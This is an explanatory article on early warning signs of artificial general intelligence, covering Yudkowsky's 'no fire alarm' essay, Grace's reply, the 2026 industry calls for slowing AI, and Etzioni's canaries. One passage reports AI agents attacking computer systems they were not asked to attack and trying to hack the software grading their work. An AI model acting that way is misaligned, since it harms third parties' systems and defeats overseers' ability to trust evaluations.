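# Early Warning Signs of Artificial General Intelligence, and Why Self-Improvement Is Among Them

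## What would count as an early warning of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Many AI developers and researchers expect it to transform science and the economy, and some fear that humans could lose control of it, so they would like to know beforehand that it is close. A warning sign is an observation, specified in advance, that should raise the estimated chance that a critical moment in AI development is near. It might be a score on a difficult test, a feat that experts named years earlier, or the share of AI research that AI systems do.

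The share of AI research done by AI has drawn the most attention of these signs, because such AI could speed up its own improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good called the extreme case an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, and several AI companies now have safety policies with thresholds for this kind of self-improvement. But judging any warning sign requires knowing what it is supposed to warn of, and the term AGI is less clearly defined than it appears.

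### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. Using adapted psychological tests, the paper scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with a particular weakness in long-term memory. A system that did most paid work well but stored little of what it learned could plausibly meet OpenAI's definition but not the paper's.

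Forecasts of AGI differ by decades depending on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, partly because full automation also requires employers to put the machines to work.

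Better evidence about what AI can do has not ended the argument over what counts as AGI. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no generally accepted test exists. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* in Scientific American, Musser interviewed researchers who disagreed about whether AGI came earlier or is still to come. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates it to the first large language models, which could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research, thinks a truly general system would learn from far less data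 than today's models do.

Under an October 2025 agreement, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts confirmed that AGI existed. The panel's verdict could also end some of Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research. In April 2026 the companies replaced that arrangement with fixed dates, 2030 for the revenue share and 2032 for Microsoft's licence to the models, according to *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* ("In fact, AGI will not arrive the way we imagine", 2026), an article in the Chinese business publication 虎嗅网.

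Even if they agree on a definition of AGI, an engineer and an economist can give very different dates for its arrival and both be right. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is used in widely available products and when it has measurable effects on society. In the electrification of American factories, productivity gains trailed adoption by two to four decades. Software spreads much faster, so the gap for AI may be shorter, but the dates can still be far apart.

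### Which moment is critical

A "critical moment" in AI can mean the arrival of AGI, the onset of self-improvement, or the last point at which anyone can still practically intervene. These may happen at different times, and not necessarily in that order.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. This could begin before AGI, since a system might be excellent at machine-learning research and poor at much else. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the onset of recursive self-improvement as a property of the whole research operation, including the human researchers, the laboratories and the computing hardware. On that view, an observer waiting for one machine that can do everything alone could miss the start.

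The last point at which intervention is practical depends on institutions as much as on technology. Suppose, for illustration, that governments need three years to agree on a pause in AI development and build the means of checking compliance, and that AI systems will begin building their own successors four years from now. Governments would then have to start within a year, and a warning sign that appeared in the third year would come too late, even if it was correct. Three years may be optimistic. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, notes that comparable regimes for other technologies took decades to build, and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. The option to intervene could also disappear gradually. Huxiu (虎嗅网) suggests that once companies have reorganised around AI and their staff have lost the old skills, they may be unable to operate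 without it, whether or not any laboratory has announced AGI.

### From an idea to a trained model

AI research covers all the work of improving AI systems. A typical project starts with a hypothesis, for example that a different mix of training data will make a model better at mathematics. A researcher designs an experiment to test it, often on a small model because large ones cost much more to train. Someone then writes the code, assembles the data, starts the run on specialised chips, watches for crashes and fixes bugs. The researcher interprets the result and decides what to try next. Researchers use the changes that work when they train a large model, and they get ideas for the next round from testing the finished model.

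*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides this labour between two jobs. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprises and decide which ideas get scarce computing power. Research engineers write and repair code, run experiments, build datasets and look for efficiency gains. The division is rough, and the report notes that little data exists on how AI researchers spend their time, but it is useful because AI has so far helped most with the engineering.

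Self-improvement comes in degrees, which differ in how much of this work people still do:

- AI assists researchers. People direct the project and do much of it themselves, and AI writes code, finds bugs or summarises results. One machine-learning researcher at the Georgetown workshop said that on well-chosen tasks AI models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours.
- AI does most of the work under human direction. People choose the problems and judge the results, and AI plans and carries out what lies between. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents designed every experiment on an open question in AI safety, but people had picked the question and written the scoring rubric.
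- AI builds its successor unaided. AI systems also decide what to pursue, and they design and train the next model without routine human guidance.

The difference between directed and unaided work is mostly who sets the goals. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an openly released model, makes the same distinction on its five-level scale of autonomy. At the fourth level, AI works independently towards objectives that people define, and at the fifth it also identifies the objectives. Contributors to that project rated their own tasks from the second level to the fourth, so a laboratory can be at several levels at once. No company has reported unaided self-improvement, and in September 2026 Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, described the position as "not there yet".

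Writers often use the same words for all three degrees and for lesser kinds of improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that "self-improvement" also covers models that revise their own answers or train on their own output, which can be useful without leading to an open-ended loop. When OpenAI published two pieces on recursive self-improvement on the same day in November 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) remarked, "I think it's their new AGI." A warning sign that refers to self-improvement therefore has to specify the degree, or it will be vague in the same way as "AGI."

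### What makes a warning sign good

A good warning sign leaves enough time to act, and how much is enough depends on the action. A company can restrict access to a model in days, but a law or treaty takes years. As the danger grows, faster research may also leave less time to notice and respond. Sarma and colleagues conclude that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative systems appear in the late 2020s.

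A warning sign should also be unlikely to miss the approach of AGI or to raise a false alarm, but these aims conflict. A demanding sign, such as an AI system designing its successor from start to finish, would raise few false alarms but might appear only when it was too late to intervene. A less demanding sign, such as AI writing most of a company's code, appears early but is compatible with many futures besides AGI.

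An early warning needs to be visible to people outside the companies. Toner and colleagues warn that an enormous acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating in the outside world. Most of what outsiders know comes from voluntary, patchy disclosure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish, among other things, how much of their research AI performs. Access for independent assessors also helps, but only partly. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative.

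Resistance to gaming matters because a published measure soon becomes a target. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, was meant to stay hard for years, but scores rose from about 43% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023. Part of such a rise can come from test questions that leak into training data. Researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues found that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option on MMLU 57% of the time. Scores can mislead even when nobody cheats, because they also depend on the software around the model. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, under the standard set-up, and 99.9% under one that preserved its reasoning between steps. A warning sign defined as "90% on ARC-AGI-3" would have appeared only under the second set-up.

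Finally, somebody should decide in advance what to do when the sign appears. OpenAI made an unusual promise of this kind in its charter, to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but the charter doesn't specify who makes that estimate. According to the newsletter writer caput, in *Their principles*, OpenAI's 2026 statement of principles drops the promise.

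How binding such a commitment should be is debatable. Sarma and colleagues favour concrete triggers, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research, but only as prompts to reassess plans. They are wary of triggers that set off a fixed response, because the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They also note that AI has already passed professional examinations and crossed other remarkable thresholds without any dramatic change in policy. That record can equally support firmer commitments, since a prompt to reassess is easy to ignore.

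### How much a sign should change an estimate

An example with invented numbers shows why false alarms matter so much. Suppose the chance of AGI within two years is 10%, and a certain sign has an 80% chance of appearing if AGI is that near and a 20% chance if it is not.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 situations that look like the present one, AGI is near (within two years) in 100, and the sign appears in 80 of those. The sign also appears in 180 of the other 900. Someone who sees the sign is therefore in one of 260 situations, and AGI is near in 80 of them. The chance has risen from 10% to 80/260, or about 31%. The sign is four times as likely when AGI is near, but AGI within two years is still less likely than not because it started out improbable.

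Now let the sign be nearly as likely in either case, at 80% and 70%. It appears in 80 of the 100 situations where AGI is near and in 630 of the 900 where it is not, so seeing it lifts the chance only to 80/710, or about 11%. The sign catches just as many true cases as before and tells the observer almost nothing. A rare sign can do much better:

| Invented sign | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if it is not | Chance of AGI after seeing the sign | Chance after looking and not seeing it |
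|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| Nearly as likely either way | 80% | 70% | 11% | 7% |
| Rare, with few false alarms | 20% | 2% | 53% | 8% |

The rare sign gives the strongest warning when it appears, but it misses four cases in five, so its absence is only weak evidence that AGI is not near. Combining several signs can make up for the weaknesses of each. Two signs like the one in the original example would raise the chance to 64% if they were independent. In practice, signs often overlap. For example, a high score on a programming test and a jump in the amount of code that AI writes may both reflect the same gain in programming skill, in which case the second sign adds little evidence.

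Nobody knows these probabilities for real signs. AGI by most definitions has not arrived, so there are no past cases to count, and people have to estimate the probabilities from their own theories of how AI progress works. Participants at the Georgetown workshop tended to fall into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to highly automated research and the other expecting a plateau much earlier. Most of them still expected companies to keep using more AI in their research. Further growth in that use would therefore be about equally likely on either view, like the sign in the table's second row. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data of this sort will settle the disagreement.

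## The argument that AGI will have no fire alarm

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that no sign short of AGI itself would settle whether AGI was near. He expected evidence to appear, but he thought people would always be able to dispute it, so there would never be a moment when everyone felt free to act. His essay compares such a moment to a fire alarm, a comparison based on a psychology experiment.

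### The smoke experiment

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to answer a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reported it, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported it only 10% of the time.

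If students in groups of three had each been as likely to report the smoke as students who were alone, at least one would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Somebody reported it in only three groups in eight, or 38%.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky. Each student tries to seem calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same, and everyone takes the calm faces to mean that nothing is wrong. In his account, visible smoke is a better reason to believe in a fire than a ringing alarm, since most alarms are false, but the alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

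The students explained their behaviour differently. Grace (2021), in a reply to Yudkowsky, quotes the psychologists' report that those who stayed put had rejected the idea of a fire. They took the smoke for steam, smog or even a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly, and nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. People often misjudge their own motives, so this does not refute Yudkowsky. An earlier experiment by the same psychologists is harder for him to explain. People who overheard what sounded like a seizure were slower to help if they believed others could hear it too, even though nobody else could see how they reacted.

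### Why Yudkowsky expects no alarm

Yudkowsky was answering people who thought AGI was too far away to work on usefully and planned to start when it was closer. He repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's reply that if astronomers learned aliens would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. The plan to wait also assumes that people will recognise when AGI is close, and Yudkowsky thinks the history of technology gives little reason to expect that.

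In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Two striking cases cannot show how often inventors are too pessimistic, and Yudkowsky grants that people also said "decades" when the answer was decades. He argues that someone who doesn't yet see how to build a thing says "fifty years" whether the missing idea is two years away or sixty, because the two situations feel the same to them.

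People outside the leading project are even less able to see AGI coming. A breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, so an average researcher's failure to see how to build AGI is little evidence about whether someone else can. Most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima.

Researchers also tend to judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work is. Yudkowsky estimated, partly from answers he got on Twitter, that one graduate student in 2017 could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. But leading researchers don't notice their work getting easier, because they move on to harder problems as soon as the old ones become routine.

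Yudkowsky suspected that most confident forecasts had no worked-out model behind them. At one conference, he asked a panel of famous AI researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best scores were then 50 to 60%, and within months a paper reported up to 70%. The Winograd prediction still stood when Yudkowsky wrote, but he cared more about the silence, because he thought people who could rule out AGI for decades should have had an answer ready about the next two years.

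Yudkowsky's other example is weaker. In a survey that Grace and colleagues ran in 2016, AI researchers put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans within 44 years, but a random subset who were asked about every occupation instead gave 121 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that the researchers were guessing. But that subset had first answered questions about individual occupations, including one they expected to be automated especially late, which may have led them to give a later date for all occupations.

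A spectacular achievement can mean either that AI has become more general or that the task was easier than people thought. The second is often right, because the impressive tasks that machines manage first tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. Some people had expected that winning at chess would require something close to general intelligence, but when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, it mainly showed that chess did not. Yudkowsky found AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that mastered the board game Go, more worrying because its methods were more general. But he could not prove that it meant AGI was ten years off, and others could still say that Go had been easy too.

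Yudkowsky concluded that there would be "no fire alarm that is not an actual running AGI", and no undisputed sign ten, five or even two years ahead, so waiting for one means not acting until it is too late. He also doubted that such a sign would help much, since a society that ignores news that aliens will arrive in thirty years will probably also respond badly to news that they will arrive in five. He suggested a test for people who feel too uncertain to act, which is to imagine that everyone else shares their estimate of the probability of AGI and thinks it right to act. If acting would then feel easy, their hesitation comes from other people and has little to do with doubt about AGI.

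### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, the researcher behind the surveys, agreed with about half of this. She was unsure whether AGI would have a fire alarm, and thought this mattered much less than Yudkowsky supposed, because people usually escape dangers without one.

Real alarms often fail to get people moving. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that added a smoke alarm, the participants sitting with actors still stayed in their seats. In another film, people who heard a fire alarm waited for instructions, then left quickly when someone in a safety vest told them to go. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace warns that this evidence is loose (nobody wrote up the rerun, for example). If it is right, though, it weakens Yudkowsky's mechanism, because a person who knows that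 groups sometimes ignore alarms cannot be sure that this group regards leaving as acceptable.

Grace thinks alarms mostly work in more modest ways. They wake people who are asleep, and they give a nervous person an impersonal reason to get up and look around. They also have the authority of whoever wrote the evacuation rules behind them, and that person could write the rules calmly and in advance, without seeming afraid. All these effects come in degrees, and none requires a single moment when everybody agrees.

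She then lists dangers that people acted on without such a moment. A few researchers were worried about the ozone layer at first. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences then supported them, and countries began banning the chemicals responsible. Concern about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, spread from a small number of scientists until it led to the Asilomar conference on safety rules, though other scientists objected throughout. People responded to climate change and Covid with a great deal of caution while arguing constantly. The closest thing to an alarm on her list is the bombing of Hiroshima, but Japan had still not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

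Grace describes concern that builds gradually, without an alarm. One person mentions a smell, another says it might be smoke, and someone goes to look. Each expression of concern makes the next less embarrassing. Social pressure slows this but doesn't stop it. Grace isn't sure that the pressure is about fear, since people find it just as hard to correct a professor's equation or be the first to dance. She calls people who are held back by being watched "groupstruck".

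Grace's examples show that caution can spread without universal agreement, but not that it spreads fast enough. She suspects that coordinated action on AI will come too late. In practice, she and Yudkowsky differ over what people should do in the meantime. Yudkowsky wants them to stop waiting for a clear signal and start work, while Grace wants them to keep weighing the evidence, correct for their own reluctance to look worried, and make it easier for others to speak up.

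She also proposes creating alarms for AGI, since people had to create the fire alarms in buildings. Someone would choose measurable AI benchmarks before they became controversial, persuade respected institutions to agree on what precautions each result should trigger, and publish how close AI had come to each benchmark. Companies could also appoint the equivalent of a fire warden, with authority to halt a project. The company thresholds for self-improvement are roughly this kind of alarm, although a company that sets its own threshold can change it.

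### Guesses at what would cause alarm

Soon after Grace's reply, a contributor to an online forum on AI risk imagined ways an alarm might come about. The writer defined a fire alarm as, roughly, something that makes 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, who wrote a book on AI alignment, sounded at the time. This is easier to meet than Yudkowsky's standard because it depends only on what researchers say, not on whether everybody else agrees. The writer admitted that the probabilities given to the scenarios were made up. They add up to more than 100% because the scenarios overlap.

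| Possible cause | Chance of a genuine alarm | Chance of a false alarm or none |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants and employees misbehave conspicuously | 30% | 30% that publicised cases bring no clear alarm |
| Investors put billions into brand-new AI companies | 20% | 15% that the alarm is false |
| A company spends around $100 billion on computing in a year | 20% | 10% that the alarm is false |
| Leading experts agree that AI is a near-term danger | 15% | No figure |
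| Self-rewriting malicious software does serious damage | 10% | 60% that major damage brings no alarm about AI |

The writer gave a further 15% probability to some other kind of alarm, and 25% to neither an alarm nor an interesting reason for its absence. The last row is the most useful because it distinguishes a frightening event from the conclusion people draw from it. If malicious software shut down hospitals, most people might blame only the criminals who released it.

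### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond human understanding or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to deliberately slow that progress. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate, which is what Yudkowsky said a fire alarm does.

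The public argument intensified in September. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems they hadn't been asked to attack, including Hugging Face's, and tried to hack the software grading their work. The forum writer also considered conspicuous misbehaviour the most likely cause of alarm.

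Amodei defends having waited until then. He argues that when others proposed a pause in 2023, the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful AI, and that studying them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. This is a serious objection to Yudkowsky's view of waiting, because some safety work may be impossible until the systems exist. But governments could have spent those three years working out how to verify a slowdown, which doesn't require a dangerous model to study.

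The other executives responded much as Grace's account of escalation would predict. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had agreed by evening, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 28 September, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, senior scientists from OpenAI and Microsoft, and others published a white paper warning that self-improving AI could compress a year of progress into weeks. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that they also called such an explosion far from certain and named obstacles, including limited computing power.

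### Common knowledge or more statements

These warnings did not create common knowledge that the danger was real. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump also rejected a slowdown and said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). The warnings also did not clearly meet the forum writer's easier test, because a count of signatures doesn't show what non-signers believe.

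Researchers also disagree about what the same facts mean. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, calls fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, replies that AI models have helped to build their successors for years, and that attempts to have them train new ones have brought only minor improvements. Yudkowsky predicted this kind of disagreement over ambiguous evidence. He even imagined that sceptics in the final years before AGI would point out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI can now do both, and the disagreement is about other things.

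Still, hardly any danger has ever met Yudkowsky's standard, as Grace's examples show, so the failure of the 2026 warnings to meet it only weakly supports the rest of his argument. He was less right about embarrassment. The heads of four leading AI companies called for a slower pace on the same day, so fear of looking foolish was evidently no longer the main thing holding them back.

Instead, critics questioned the companies' motives. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know it was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the companies, or an election-season trick. Outside experts interviewed for PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) likewise thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of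 their own oversight. Neither Yudkowsky nor Grace discusses at length the problem that the people best placed to warn about self-improving AI work for companies that profit from it. This gives others a reason to doubt their warnings that they would not have with a fire alarm.

The warnings did lead to some action. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access much like that of employees. On 29 September six companies, including Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and board oversight, but Trump described it only as "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Meta was able to accept the text while its chief executive opposed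 a slowdown.

International cooperation has made less progress. After Trump's summit with President Xi, The Star reported that he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). However, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

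By early December, the clearest voluntary limits on the speed of AI development came from Anthropic. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. It is also delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants a full stop, found the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that dangerous capabilities might be six model generations away once self-improvement takes off, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

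The smoke experiment doesn't capture this last difficulty. A student who decides that the smoke is dangerous can walk out and be safer, whatever the others do. An AI company that slows down alone may lose its lead while its rivals create the same danger, so its managers can have a reason to keep going even when they are fully convinced of the danger. Common knowledge would help rivals coordinate, but they would also need a way to check that the others were keeping their word. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, far longer than the one Anthropic has adopted. A legal wait would also bind Anthropic's American competitors, which may be why he is willing to accept a longer one.

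## Milestones that experts named in advance

People who want a warning of AGI can name in advance the achievements that would show it was getting closer. In February 2020, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed four milestones in an article for MIT Technology Review. He called them canaries, after the birds that coal miners took underground because bad air would overcome a canary before it harmed the miners.

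Etzioni thought that fears of a malevolent superintelligence were overblown and distracted people from problems such as unemployment and privacy. In an interview later that year, Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?*, he said he was tired of speculation on both sides and wanted something more empirical. If the canaries collapsed, AI was a lot closer than he had thought. Otherwise, dangerous AI was still hypothetical, and perhaps decades or even centuries away.

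He did not count victories at Go and other games, because people had done most of the work of framing the problem and designing the solution. He also left out the full Turing test, in which a person talks to a computer and tries to tell whether it is human. A machine that passed a rigorous version would already have human-level intelligence, so the warning would come too late.

### What became of Etzioni's canaries

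Etzioni's first canary, or early warning sign, was a machine that could formulate its own learning problems. He compared machine learning to the feeding of baby penguins, whose parents catch and chew their fish for them. People decide what a system should learn, label the data and choose the measure of error, and the computer only finds the statistical patterns. A person learning to drive does all of this alone, for example by noticing that they keep getting parallel parking wrong and practising it at weekends.

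AI systems can now do much of this work once somebody gives them a goal. In the Anthropic project of April 2026, for instance, the agents designed the experiments but did not choose the question. Etzioni's description of this canary covers both setting up a learning experiment and deciding what is worth learning, and the canary has collapsed only in the first sense.

Etzioni chose self-driving cars as the second canary, or warning sign, because driving requires life-critical decisions in real time, in an unpredictable physical world among other people. AI could fail catastrophically in unusual situations, such as when someone in a wheelchair crosses the street. He favoured allowing limited self-driving cars on the road as soon as they reduced accidents, but would consider the milestone reached only when they drove as well as people.

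The robotaxi company Waymo has a strong claim to have passed that point on city streets. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for average human drivers over the same distance. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the data come from urban roads that the company had mapped in advance.

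Waymo's driverless cars have done worse on freeways. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" after three entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that similar incidents had led to restrictions in May and continued despite the company's corrections. Waymo said that nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company still operates in 15 American cities. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, does not consider the cars autonomous even there, because remote staff step in when the cars have trouble.

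Waymo's crash rate suggests that Etzioni's second canary, self-driving cars, has collapsed. But in construction zones and around police operations, the cars still make mistakes that an attentive person would avoid. Etzioni chose driving because it involves unusual situations like these.

The third canary was an AI doctor. In 2020 AI could already read some medical images better than people, but a doctor also has to interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues. *Building Medical Superintelligence*, which Microsoft AI published in October 2026, describes a study in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the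 system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The simulated cases cover much of the questioning and reasoning that Etzioni had in mind, but not other parts of the job, such as examining a patient in pain or adjusting a treatment over several months.

Self-driving cars and AI doctors also need permission to operate. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post from the week his article appeared, argued that using them in practice would already require solving limited versions of the AI safety problem. These milestones can therefore be reached long after AI is capable of them, which makes them poor early warnings.

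Etzioni named limited versions of the Turing test as the fourth canary. He had told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa replied, "I don't know that one." He reasoned that a machine that couldn't work out what "it" meant was not about to take over the world, and said the sign to watch for was a substantive dialogue on a rich topic.

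This warning sign has appeared. In a 2025 experiment by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people had five-minute text conversations with a human and with GPT-4.5, which had been told to adopt a persona. They judged the model to be the human 73% of the time. Etzioni wanted a test harder to pass by charm, and told Stanford HAI that he would begin with the full SAT, the American college entrance exam, including the essays. Current models do well on far harder questions. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning across many disciplines.

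Etzioni wrote that a collapsing canary would leave "ample time" to design off-switches and decide which lines AI should not cross. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objected that this contradicted the rest of his argument. It agreed that an AI doctor, or a machine that framed its own learning problems, would mean human-level AI was close. But it argued that this would be late to start preparing, much as it would be late to start funding disease control after the first local outbreak.

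In the past six years, a difficulty has emerged that neither of them discussed. Most of Etzioni's milestones have been reached only in part, at different times, and under some descriptions but not others, so they haven't given the clear signal that a canary's collapse gives in a mine. Anyone who planned to start work when the milestones were reached would have had trouble choosing a date.

### A map of which abilities depend on which

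Etzioni chose his canaries using his own judgement. In 2020 Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a more systematic method in *Canaries in Technology Mines*. Both worked at institutes that studied large-scale risks, Cremer at Oxford and Whittlestone at Cambridge. They wanted to find milestones that would unlock many others, because reaching such a milestone might suddenly speed up AI progress.

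The method starts with interviews. Few experts are trained to forecast human-level AI, but machine-learning researchers know where their own methods fail, and psychologists know which human abilities machines seem to lack. Interviewers therefore ask about limitations and turn each one into a milestone. For example, if an expert says that AI cannot learn from a few examples, learning from a few examples becomes a milestone.

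A group of experts next draws a causal graph, a diagram in which each milestone is a point. An arrow from one point to another means that progress on the first makes progress on the second more likely. Finally, the group chooses the points with unusually many outgoing arrows as canaries. *Artificial Canaries*, the 2021 version of this work by Cremer and Whittlestone, also accepts bottlenecks, which are milestones that provide the only route to something important.

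They tried the method on "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as AI that matches an average adult on the main cognitive measures needed for economically relevant tasks. They interviewed 25 people: nine in machine learning, five in computer science with a specialty in AI, three in philosophy, two each in cognitive psychology and mathematics, and one each in animal cognition, neuroscience, neuro-informatics and engineering. One opening question was what deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, would never be able to do.

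The answers produced 34 milestones, including common sense, causal reasoning, grammar and object permanence (knowing that a thing still exists when it is out of sight). Some probably describe the same ability in different words, because the list keeps each expert's own terms.

Two canaries came out of the 2020 map:

- Symbol-like representations, which break an input into abstract, separate parts that can be recombined. The map has arrows from these to grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
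- Flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, retrieve it in new circumstances and revise it.

The 2021 version added a third, the ability to reason about things that cannot be seen directly, such as another person's intentions.

The number of experts makes these results look stronger than they are. The 25 interviewees supplied the milestones, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew all the arrows on the map themselves. They describe it as one of many possible maps and call its results preliminary. They also warn that machine-learning researchers may overrate the importance of their own specialities, and that experts from other fields may not know what current systems can do.

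The branch around flexible memory shows how the reasoning works. One arrow leads into it from compact representations, because a system cannot usefully store everything it perceives in full detail. Five arrows lead out:

| Ability that flexible memory should help unlock | Reason for the arrow |
|---|---|
| Reinterpreting old data | The system has to find what it stored and alter it when new information arrives |
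| Learning from changing data | Earlier knowledge needs correcting as the data change |
| Continual learning | New knowledge has to be added over time |
| Coping with "brittle" environments, where rewards are rare and delayed | The system has to remember which past actions led to which results |
| Analogical reasoning | A comparison requires retrieving an earlier case |

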